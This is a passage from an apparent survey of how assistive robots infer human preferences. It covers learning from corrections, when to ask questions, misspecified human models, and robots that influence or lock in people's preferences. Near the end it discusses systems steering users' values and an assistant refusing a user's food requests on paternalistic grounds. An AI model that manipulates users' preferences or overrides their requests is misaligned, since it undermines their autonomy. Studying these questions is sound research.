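The study's title refers to values, but the researchers assigned the players their priorities. The study in which people pushed a robot's arm to convey an objective has the same limit, because those people had also been given their objective.

Telling people what the robot has learned may be especially useful when several people teach it. If Omar has already shown the robot where the cup goes, Ruth may waste time teaching it the same thing. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated second teacher, whose lessons they could not see. In some conditions, the robot began each of the person's rounds by showing two arrangements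 and marking the one it had learned to prefer. It chose the arrangements either to summarise its estimate of the preferences or to correct the person's most likely mistake about that estimate.

Corrective statements left the robot with a better final estimate than summaries or no statements, but the gains were small (0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations of the within-person differences). During participants' own turns, the robot did not improve significantly more with corrective statements than with summaries. A plain summary may therefore be nearly as good for someone teaching a robot at home, and it doesn't require the robot to model what that person thinks the robot knows.

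### Whether learning a person's values raises trust

Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between their three groups, even though the scouts understood some players better than others. They suggest that the scouts may have seemed trustworthy to everyone because they always reached their destination.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) let people set their own priorities. In a simulated town, 54 students searched 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a robot advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which protected their health but took time. One version of the robot never learned how the student weighed health against time. A second learned this but used it only to predict the student's behaviour, and the third adopted the student's weights as its own.

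In the first experiment, with 30 students, the learning robots started with a good estimate based on earlier participants. Adopting each student's own weights did not significantly improve trust or performance, and students were less willing to rely on the robot that did this than on the one that never learned. In the second experiment, with 24 students, the robots started without such an estimate. Average trust was 65 out of 100 for the robot that adopted the student's weights, compared with 42 and 45 for the others. Students followed its advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 with the others, and reported a lower workload. Team performance was slightly but not significantly higher.

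Learning a person's values therefore seems to raise trust mainly when the robot would otherwise have a poor idea of them. This supports Newman's approach of starting with other people's preferences, although students at one university may be easier to predict than the general public. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports the same 24-person experiment and adds simulations of other levels of danger. Mismatched values reduced trust in the robot much more when threats were common than when they were rare.

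Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance may have stayed the same because the students had enough information to decide well without the robot. A robot that loads the dishwasher itself can't rely on Ruth to overrule its bad choices, so learning what she wants could matter more for the result. The experiment didn't test this, because its robot only made recommendations.

### When a question is worth asking

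A question takes time and attention, but so does a wrong guess. The earlier rule for acting unasked used the probability $p$ of a right guess, the $s$ seconds it saves and the $c$ seconds a wrong one costs. Acting therefore saves $ps-(1-p)c$ on average. Now suppose that asking and answering a question takes $q$ seconds. If the answer settles the matter, asking saves $s-q$. The robot should therefore ask rather than act when

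$$(1-p)(s+c) > q$$

provided that $q$ is less than $s$, since otherwise the help isn't worth the question. The table uses $s=10$ and $q=5$, so asking always saves 5 seconds.

| Choice | Sure of best guess | Cost of a mistake | Acting saves | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo's morsel, after one push | 69% | 30 s | −2.4 s | Ask |
| Leo's morsel, after two pushes | 89% | 30 s | 5.6 s | Act |
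| Which rack for Ruth's mug | 69% | 3 s | 6.0 s | Act |
| Whether Ruth's crystal can go in | 99% | 1 hour | −26.1 s | Ask |

BALI's rule would treat the first and third choices the same if the robot's belief were the same in both, because the rule is based on the robot's uncertainty and not on how bad a mistake would be. The rule could also make the robot ask whether the person wants oatmeal or parfait when the next step is to fetch a bowl either way.

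Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that makes this kind of comparison for requests in ordinary language. It simulates the person's answer to a possible question and estimates how much the answer would improve its action, minus a penalty for asking. It also simulates how the person would correct it if it acted at once, and it asks only if asking scores higher. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than a system that always asked. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often calculated that a question would bring no benefit.

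Language models simulated all of these users and reliably corrected mistakes. In the study by Wang and colleagues, however, people supervising a poorly performing robot arm often did not correct its mistakes. A robot should therefore penalise a wrong guess by more than the time it takes to undo, because the user may never undo it.

The choice of measure also affects how often a robot appears to ask too much. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the share of correct actions by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60, the same as one that asks at every second step and is right 90% of the time. A robot that asks at every step and is always right scores 0.50. This measure may suit a robot that fetches cups, but not one that handles medicines. In tests with ten simulated people over several days, robots that could ask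 questions were more accurate and scored higher on this measure than robots that could not.

Some questions are less of a burden than they seem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which concerns software agents, points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Ruth's robot could likewise load the plates while she decides about the crystal. It may also be able to use her answer again the next day, although it could learn the same thing from a correction.

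The robot can also wait for more behaviour instead of asking. Leo was going to push the joystick a second time anyway, and that push makes a question about his morsel unnecessary. But waiting won't help with options a person may never have noticed, such as the dishwasher's programme for delicate glass.

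## Where the robot's model of the person is wrong

A robot can become sure of a wrong answer even if its sensors and arithmetic are perfect, because every inference also depends on its model of the person, which may be wrong. It will then neither wait for more evidence nor ask the person what they want.

### Limited ability and overlooked options

Suppose Leo steers the arm to bring him a full cup of coffee. He wants the cup upright, but he has a tremor and his joystick controls only two movements at a time, so even his best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The noisily rational model compares what a person did with what they could have done instead. If the robot counts spilling nothing as one of Leo's options, it will infer that he likes spilling coffee.

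The table shows the calculation for a robot that starts with equal probabilities for two explanations: Leo wants to keep as much coffee as possible, or he wants to spill as much as possible. Each quarter of a cup is worth one point, and β = 1.

| Outcomes the robot thinks Leo could have produced | Belief that he wants to keep the coffee, after one attempt | After three such attempts |
|---|---|---|
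| Spilling 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Spilling 75% or 100% | 73% | 95% |
| Spilling 75% only | 50% | 50% |

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, use a similar coffee example to argue that a robot should err towards underestimating what people can do. They prove this for the case where the person always picks the best option they have and the robot expects them to. If the robot overestimates the person's options, it can become certain of the wrong reward, whereas if it underestimates them, at worst it learns nothing, as in the last row.

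The robot still has to decide which options to include. It could wait for Leo to show it the worse ones, but people avoid those. If Leo can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that he will turn it over even once in 50 attempts. The robot therefore invents alternatives by altering his attempts. It shifts a path slightly, as if his hand had slipped, or looks for a similar path with steadier commands or fewer of them. For fewer commands, it solves

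$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2$$

Here $\xi$ is Leo's path, $U$ is a sequence of joystick commands, $g(U)$ is the path those commands would produce, and λ sets how strongly the robot favours fewer commands over a closer match. Leo would probably have spilled even more with less steering, so the robot infers that he was trying to keep the cup upright.

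Jonnavittula and Losey simulated people with various limits, such as someone who had to guide three cars but could steer only one at a time. Their method recovered what these people wanted, while a robot that assumed they had no limits became overconfident. They then had ten students control a robot arm with a two-axis joystick in three tasks that the researchers had made impossible to do properly. In one, a cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. Their method learned more accurate weights than the robot that assumed no limits, and the students rated it significantly higher.

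The researchers imposed the limits, so they knew the mistakes were unintended. At home, Leo may not always care whether the cup is level. The method treats each attempt as close to the best he can do, so it could then infer that he cares more about keeping the cup level than he does.

An option can also be unavailable because the person has not noticed it, like the dishwasher programme for delicate glass that Ruth never found. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without seeing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

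Freedman and colleagues simulated different mismatches between the options a person had and the options the robot assumed they had. In the median case, the mismatch did no harm because it did not change the robot's belief enough to change its actions. The worst results came when each list of options included some that the other lacked, and the best option was one that only the robot thought was available. In the extreme case, the person's choice looked like the worst possible one for what they really wanted, so the robot inferred that they wanted the opposite.

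In these simulations, robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey proved the reverse, but their proof covers a robot that expects perfect choices. If the robot expects noisy choices, an extra option can weaken the evidence from the person's choice. When Leo first pushed left towards his three morsels, that push favoured A over C by 7.4 to 1. If the joystick had offered a fourth push that was just as good for A and just as bad for C, the ratio would have been only 4.8 to 1, because someone who wanted A would often have used the other push. Assuming fewer options is therefore not always the cautious choice, and the effect also depends on which options the robot leaves out.

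### Reasons the robot has no feature for

Omar pushes the robot's arm to keep his coffee away from his shirt. The robot's model of his preferences includes the distance to his laptop, the height above the table and the efficiency of the motion, but not the distance to his body. It will therefore attribute the push to one of the features it has, even if it keeps probabilities for all the preferences it can represent instead of a single best guess.

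Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues detect this by having the robot infer β along with the weights θ (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020). If some set of weights explains what Omar does, his behaviour looks reliable under those weights and the robot infers a high β for them. If no weights explain it, his behaviour looks almost random and the robot infers a low β for all of them. The robot can then ask him what he meant or disregard the input. The team fixes the overall size of the weights because the robot could not otherwise separate it from β.

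This calculation is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections the robot estimates β from how efficient the push was. Let $u$ be the push, and let $u^*$ be the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person minds the effort. Say the robot knows only about the cup's height, with $k = 7$ and λ = 0.5. Omar uses a push of size 5 to turn the cup upright, which also lowers it a little. A push of size 1 straight down would have lowered it just as much, so $\hat\beta$ is 7/24, or 0.3. If he had wanted the cup lower and had pushed almost straight down with a force of 1.2, $\hat\beta$ would be 7/0.44, or 16.

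Using data from earlier users, the robot turns this estimate into a probability $p$ that its features explain the push. It then scales the usual update for corrections by $p$:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

When $p$ is close to zero, the robot learns almost nothing from the push.

Bobu and colleagues first tried the idea on demonstrations by 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee. When people avoided a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right explanation. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low in every explanation. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people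 cared about the laptop. The method can therefore fail to detect a missing feature that tends to vary with a known one.

In a user study, 12 people corrected the robot while it moved. When it lacked the relevant feature, the new rule left its behaviour significantly closer to what the person had asked for than the ordinary update did. When it had the feature, the two rules did equally well. Participants noticed less incorrect learning with the new rule, but did not feel that the robot understood them or did the task any better. That makes sense, because a robot that disregards a correction avoids learning something false but still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

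To fix the angle, the robot needs the missing feature. Bobu proposes that people teach the robot this feature directly, with input designed for that purpose. This is less convenient than letting the robot learn from everyday behaviour, though people may only have to do it once for each feature.

Low confidence can also have other causes. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path lowered the cup at once, and the gradual motion looked like a poor attempt. A tremor could have the same effect. Leo's pushes may always be inefficient, and a robot that set $p$ using people with steady hands might dismiss corrections it could have understood. It would need to learn what a deliberate push from Leo looks like.

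A robot can also fail in the opposite way, by being overconfident. Bobu extended the approach to joystick control in CASA, which stayed overconfident on unfamiliar tasks in the comparison with SARI. A robot with more features has more ways to explain an action, including wrong ones, so it may need to see many different actions before it detects that its model is missing something.

### People who are mistaken or still learning

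Ruth asks for tea and tells the robot to fetch the ladder and take the good leaves from the top shelf. She doesn't know that it can't climb ladders. The nearest leaves are old ones at the bottom of the cupboard. If the robot ignored her plan and used those, it would meet her literal request but not give her the good leaves she wanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, use an example like this to show that a plan based on a false belief can still reveal a goal.

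Their robot simulates the plan using Ruth's beliefs about what it can do, and works out the situation she expects at the end. Everything she wants must be part of that situation:

$$G^* \subseteq T(\pi_H, I_H, D_H)$$

Here $G^*$ is her true goal, $\pi_H$ is her plan, $I_H$ is the starting situation as she sees it, $D_H$ is what she believes the robot can do, and $T$ gives the result. She expects that she will have tea, that it will be made with good leaves, that the ladder will be next to the cupboard, and that the robot will have used the ladder. She has already asked for tea, so the robot has to find out which of the other three facts matter to her, which leaves $2^3 = 8$ possible goals. If it learns that she cares about the leaves but not the ladder, it can look for another way to reach the leaves.

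Asking "Is tea all you want?" would not work well, because people leave out what they take for granted. The method also requires knowing what Ruth believes about the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan measured the algorithm's computational performance but did not measure how well it works with people.

Ruth can also plan badly while knowing all the facts. Suppose she fills the front of the bottom rack first because it is closest, without thinking about the large pan she has yet to load. When the pan no longer fits, a robot that expects noisy but unbiased planning may infer that she doesn't care much about getting it clean. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid world where a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. A robot using the noisily rational model can explain this choice only if the two rewards are almost equal. In the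 paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did, so a robot that knew Ruth was short-sighted could still learn a lot from her.

People may also still be finding out what they like. Suppose Omar has bought a coffee machine and is trying the drinks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a robot can infer from such choices under two models of how people learn.

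A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. From this person's choices, the robot can learn which option is best, but generally not how good the others are. If Omar makes espresso every day, he may like all the drinks equally or dislike everything except espresso, and no algorithm can tell which is true from his choices alone.

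The other model is a person who chooses noisily according to current estimates of how much they like each option, with estimates that approach the truth. Here the lesser choices are informative too. The robot records the share $p(a)$ of occasions on which Omar chose each drink $a$, and scores it relative to the average over all $|A|$ drinks:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\right)$$

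If Omar has made 60 espressos, 30 lattes and 10 teas, and β = 1, the scores are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if Omar's own estimates improve fast enough, the robot's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of choices. The guarantee is weaker when Omar rarely chooses one of the drinks. The robot also has to know β.

These purely theoretical results show that early mistakes need not ruin the inference, but they depend on people eventually learning what they like. Omar may never learn this if he settles on espresso before trying the drink he would have liked best.

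### How far a small error can distort the reward

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to improve models of people either by adding details by hand, such as a known bias, or by learning from data how people plan. Neither approach will produce a perfect model, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

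*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the robot's model of a person can lead to a large error in what it infers the person wants. When actions can vary continuously, then for any model and any data there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the robot infers the wrong weights, meaning how much the person cares about each thing. The squared error in these weights is more than half the largest possible. However, this person has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

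They also prove a more encouraging result, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising it further must never make that action more likely again. In that case

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred weights, $\theta^*$ are the true ones, $D$ is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the squared error in the weights.

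Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who overestimated their control over events or undervalued later rewards. They also used data from ten people playing a lunar-lander game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In every test, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model got closer to the behaviour. But each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left far fewer ways to misinterpret a person than there are in a kitchen.

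In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and do not establish whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring the distance between reward functions directly. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for a clean plate are close together, but the first makes the robot wash plates and the second makes it avoid washing them. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

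*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor γ, the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. This is because behaviour does not reveal rewards that cancel out. Suppose the reward function adds 9 points when Ruth picks up a plate and subtracts 10 when she puts it down one step later. At γ = 0.9, the later loss counts as 9 and the total is zero, so a robot that assumes this γ cannot tell from her behaviour whether the reward function includes these points. But if Ruth's γ is really 0.5, the loss counts as only 5, and picking up a plate and putting it down again earns 4 points.

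This failure can occur only if the reward function can express such a bonus, and one built from a few well-chosen features may not be able to. Restricting the features therefore protects against some errors but makes it more likely that a relevant feature is missing. Better models of people will probably improve the inferred reward in most cases, but Milli and Dragan's example is an exception.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

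More data can correct some of these errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can, by itself, separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. Their argument goes as follows:

1. What a person does depends on a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. Together they produce a policy $\pi = p(R)$, meaning what the person would do in every situation.
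2. Watching the person can at best reveal π.
3. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly this π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the robot assumes something about the planner.
4. The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, here the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
5. Any pair of planner and reward contains enough information to work out π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd pairs consist of little more than π, so they are among the simplest.
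6. A sensible pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. This takes extra information, so it is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

Suppose Ruth normally protects her crystal but wedges it against a frying pan when she is tired. Each row of the table gives an explanation that fits everything she does.

| What Ruth wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Her crystal to survive | Well, but with mistakes when tired |
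| To do exactly what she does, including wedging the crystal when tired | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores what she wants |
| Her crystal to break | As if she wanted it to survive, with mistakes when tired |

Nothing Ruth does next can resolve this doubt, unlike the one about plastic and small things on the top rack, because the four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't even separate the first row from the last, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

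The first three steps are hard to dispute. Step 5 depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for step 6 but do not prove it. Even without step 6, preferring simplicity would not rule out the reversed explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge what someone wants and which of that person's actions were mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A designer could give the robot some of these assumptions. Assuming noisy rationality would be too strong, because the robot would interpret systematic mistakes as preferences. A weaker assumption might be that people rarely want to break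 their own belongings. The designer would still have to decide whose assumptions to use, since judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand against a confident Bob. She stays in. She may want to win and have calculated from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her action fits either aim, but an observer who saw her calculation could tell which one she had, provided they knew what its parts meant.

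A robot can't inspect Ruth's reasoning, but it can ask why she wedged the glass against the pan. Her answer is also behaviour, so the robot has to assume that she is honest and knows her own reasons. With an answer like "I was tired", this assumption seems safer than treating her mistakes as random.

A robot may also be able to help without working out the whole reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a no-regret learner choosing repeatedly from the same options, each worth between 0 and 1. If Omar loses at most $f(T)$ in total over $T$ choices while he learns what he likes, a robot that always makes the drink he chose last time loses at most $1 + f(T)$. This still assumes that Omar learns to choose well, so the argument about planners and rewards still applies. The robot can make his espresso without knowing how he ranks the other drinks, but if the coffee runs out, it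 needs to know whether he would rather have tea or nothing.

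## When the robot changes the behaviour, or the behaviour misstates the value

The methods so far mostly assume that what a person wants is settled before the robot acts. But a robot that reaches for a cup before anyone asks for it may influence which cup the person takes.

### A robot that moves first

Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, looked for this kind of influence in 99 people choosing sweets. Each person sat opposite a robot arm, with three bins of mostly unfamiliar sweets between them. They had five seconds to look before buttons lit up, then pressed one to choose a bin. The robot handed them that bin so they could take a sweet to keep. It predicted their choice from how often they looked at each bin, giving recent looks more weight and ignoring looks at the robot.

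The robot waited for the button in the first two rounds, the first of which was practice. Before the buttons lit up in the third round, 33 people saw it move towards the bin they seemed most likely to choose, another 33 saw it move towards the least likely bin, and the rest saw it stay still.

When the robot moved towards the predicted bin, 42% of people took that bin, compared with 33% when it stayed still. This difference was not significant, and neither was the corresponding one for the least likely bin. People took the bin the robot moved towards significantly more often when it was the most likely bin than when it was the least likely one, but that would happen even if they ignored the robot, as long as gaze predicts choice at all.

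Newman, Biswas and colleagues therefore report only trends and comments that suggest the robot influenced people. After the robot moved towards the least likely bin, gaze became a much worse guide to people's choices, then recovered, as if they had started deciding again. When the robot stayed still, gaze became steadily more informative. One participant felt the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and switched from their original choice because of it. Another briefly considered switching but didn't, because they wanted to make the robot's job easier. If some people resist the robot's suggestion and others go along with it, the two effects will partly cancel out in the averages.

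The study also had only 33 people per group, so it could reliably have detected an effect only if it roughly doubled the share of people taking the suggested bin, from a third to two thirds. A much smaller influence could still matter in a home, where the robot would act every day. But an earlier experiment that the team cites found that robots had less influence on people who had become familiar with them.

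The timing of people's looks makes it hard for a robot to avoid influencing their decisions. A model the team trained afterwards was right about 90% of the time, but only from about a second and a half before people pressed the button. Four seconds before the press, neither this model nor the original predicted well. A robot that moves early enough to save much time may therefore move before the person has decided, and its movement can then influence the decision.

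### Measuring an intention without changing it

To show that a robot changed someone's mind, researchers have to know what that person wanted beforehand. They could ask, but someone who hasn't decided may make a choice just to answer, and someone who has named a choice may feel committed to it. If they ask afterwards, people may invent a reason that fits what they did. Even wearing an eye tracker can change where people look, because it reminds them that someone is watching.

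Newman, Biswas and colleagues call this the observer's paradox. They used an eye tracker that people didn't have to wear, advertised the study as a "handover game", and asked nothing about people's reasoning until the end. As a result, they never learned what anyone had originally wanted and had to rely on the gaze prediction, which was right only 44% of the time in the second round, compared with 33% for guessing. Hiding the purpose also led some people to choose bins to test whether the robot could reach them all, which may be why the prediction did no better than chance in the third round when the robot stayed still.

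A home robot that asks questions has the same problem. "Would you like the blue mug?" makes Ruth think of the blue mug. "Which mug would you like?" probably influences her less, but takes more effort to answer.

### When the robot confirms its own guess

A robot that learns from the results of its own help can mistake behaviour it caused for evidence of what a person wants. Suppose it guesses that Ruth likes the blue mug and brings it to her every morning. She slightly prefers the white one, but uses the blue one because it is already on the table. The robot counts this as a choice of the blue mug, becomes more confident in its guess and brings the same mug again. The robot that followed people's glances to the wrong mug, and then treated their worried looks as confirmation, was in the same kind of loop.

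Bayes' rule can handle this if the robot accounts for how likely Ruth would be to accept the blue mug even if she preferred the white one. The table uses made-up acceptance rates to show how much this matters when the robot starts out 50% sure that she prefers the blue mug.

| What the robot assumes | Accepts if she prefers blue | Accepts if she prefers white | Belief in blue after one acceptance | After five |
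|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses as freely as from the cupboard | 90% | 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| She usually goes along with it | 95% | 80% | 54% | 70% |
| She often objects if it is wrong | 95% | 40% | 70% | 99% |

If Ruth usually goes along with the robot, a refusal is much better evidence than an acceptance. Under the second row's assumptions, if she got up and fetched the white mug on one morning, the robot's belief that she prefers the white mug would rise from 50% to 80%.

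The robot can also make her acceptance more informative by telling her what it has inferred. Researchers who compared assistive arms with and without this feedback found that it made people more likely to intervene when the robot had misread them and more likely to let go of the controls when it was right. They then changed the robot's learning algorithm to account for this. In a second study, combining communication with learning seemed to work better than either alone. Ruth's robot could also occasionally leave both mugs out and see which one she picks up.

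None of this helps if using the blue mug for a year makes Ruth prefer it. The robot's belief is then correct, but only because the robot's actions changed her preference. Newman calls for studies of how people's preferences change as robots do more of their chores.

### People who adapt to the robot

People also change their signals once they see how a robot responds. In *ASHA*, 12 people used their gaze to make a simulated robot arm flip switches and reach for bottles. Some looked at the target. Others looked past it when the arm went wrong, or stared at the far side of the screen. One person looked at the switch next to the correct one to pull the arm further over. Another noticed that the arm kept missing the switches on the left, so they looked further left to compensate. In a later round the arm had the opposite fault, and the same person looked as far right as possible.

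Participants tended to agree that they had changed their gaze to compensate for the system's flaws, with average ratings of about 5.5 out of 7 in the switch task. A look to the far left could therefore mean that the person wanted the left switch or that the arm had gone too far right, depending on what the arm had just done.

A system that keeps learning can partly adapt to these changes. The researchers first calibrated their system on people's gaze as they watched videos of the arm. Without further learning, it succeeded on the first attempt at 41% of switch tasks and 65% of bottle tasks. These figures rose to 52% and 74% when it kept learning from whether people marked each attempt as a success. The extra learning may have helped because people's gaze differs when they control an arm rather than watch it, though the lighting or their head position may also have changed. Recordings such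 as HARMONIC, in which the robot did not respond to gaze, may therefore be a poor guide to how people look at a robot that does.

### Serving preferences that the robot can change

If a robot can change what people want, its designer has to decide whether it should serve their old preferences or their new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's state of mind θ, and an action can change θ as well as the world. The system influences a person if it makes their reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

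Their main example is a system that could turn someone into a conspiracy theorist, but the same structure applies to an evening snack. Omar's doctor has told him to cut down on sugar. At first he would rate an evening with biscuits at −10, because he regrets eating them. One such evening brings back his old habit, and he then rates each further one at +10. An evening without biscuits is worth 0. The robot is deciding whether to bring him biscuits on each of the next five evenings.

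| Whose judgement counts | Value of five evenings with biscuits | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's on each evening | −10 + 4 × 10 = 30 | Brings them |
| Omar's at the start | 5 × (−10) = −50 | Doesn't bring them |
| Omar's at the end | 5 × 10 = 50 | Brings them |

Carroll and colleagues compare the first rule to recommender systems that maximise engagement, and the third to the usual way of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), their framework implies that inverse reinforcement learning favours early preferences, which is closest to the second rule. That rule looks safest here only because the robot met Omar before he was back in the habit. If it had learned his preferences while he was eating biscuits every night, it would keep bringing them, and might tempt him back if he stopped. Carroll and colleagues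 call this reward lock-in.

Planning less far ahead only partly solves the problem. A robot that plans for one evening has no reason to accept Omar's regret now in return for high ratings later. But it also ignores slow harm, so if he is already in the habit of eating biscuits, it will bring him ones he enjoys tonight even if they harm his health.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, ParetoUD. The robot may follow a plan π only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

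$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Among the plans that pass, the robot picks one that no other beats on one reward function without doing worse on another. Omar's initial reward function rates the biscuits below doing nothing, so the robot doesn't bring them. But suppose the same numbers described physiotherapy exercises that Omar would hate on the first evening and value from then on. The rule would also forbid the robot to encourage those, although many people would welcome the encouragement. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems harmful or beneficial, depending on the story.

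Doing nothing is also an odd standard for someone who depends on a robot. If Leo's robot does nothing, he may not eat. Almost any help is better than that, so the rule would permit help that steers him towards whatever food is easiest to pick up.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, each of which either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They still hope for acceptable compromises, since people manage to help one another without a complete theory of changing preferences. *Constructive Alignment* responds that caution alone makes alignment trivial, and proposes governing preference change. Somebody must still decide which changes are improvements. For the exercises, the obvious person is Omar, provided he agrees to the plan before it starts and can stop it at any time.

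### When people act against their own values

Omar's biscuits would be a problem even if the robot had no influence on him, because his behaviour conflicts with something he says he cares about. Newman gives the example of people who say they want to be safe but ride a motorcycle without a helmet. A robot that learned only from watching them would not bring them the helmet. Newman suggests that interviews could reveal values that behaviour during a task does not, and that a robot could use both interviews and behaviour. The thesis leaves open what the robot should do when the two conflict.

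Suppose Omar has told the robot about his doctor's advice, and at ten in the evening he asks for biscuits. One view is that the robot should go by what he does. It is his body, and people may tell an interviewer what they think they ought to say. His choices also reflect trade-offs that a general statement about health leaves out. The objection is that the robot would make his lapses easier. If Omar keeps the biscuits on a high shelf so that he has to fetch a chair, the effort gives him time to reconsider, and a robot that hands them down takes away that time.

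Another view is that the robot should follow the values he states or would endorse on reflection. This view is strongest if he asked for it in advance, as Alice does in Carroll and colleagues' paper. She tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction. The objection is that refusing her would be paternalistic, since she may have changed her mind for good reasons and the assistant would be overruling an adult about what she eats. Someone also has to decide which of her instructions she would endorse on reflection. A refusal matters more to a disabled user. If the robot refuses to bring the biscuits, Omar can get them himself, but Leo may have no other way to get them.

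The robot could instead follow the norms of its role, an approach that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour for AI systems in general. A home carer might mention the doctor's advice once and then bring the biscuits, while a nurse on a ward with a prescribed diet might not bring them. With these norms as its standard, the robot doesn't have to guess which desire is the real one. But a household robot may act as waiter, carer and exercise coach in the same evening, and these roles have different norms. The norms can also be paternalistic, or suit an institution better than the people it looks after.

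A reasonable compromise is to hold the robot to a stricter standard when it acts without being asked. It could bring Omar biscuits when he asks but never offer them, even if he eats them regularly, because he has said he wants to eat fewer. This respects his decisions without turning each lapse into a routine. The compromise doesn't help Alice, though, who wanted protection from her own later requests.

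*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses a related problem with algorithms that learn from people's engagement. When engagement doesn't match people's real interests, they have to think far enough ahead to steer the algorithm. This becomes much easier if they can send a signal that takes effort but brings no direct reward. A robot could similarly let Alice ban unhealthy food and make the ban take ten minutes of effort to lift, so that she could still change her mind but not on a whim.

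### One dishwasher and two preferences

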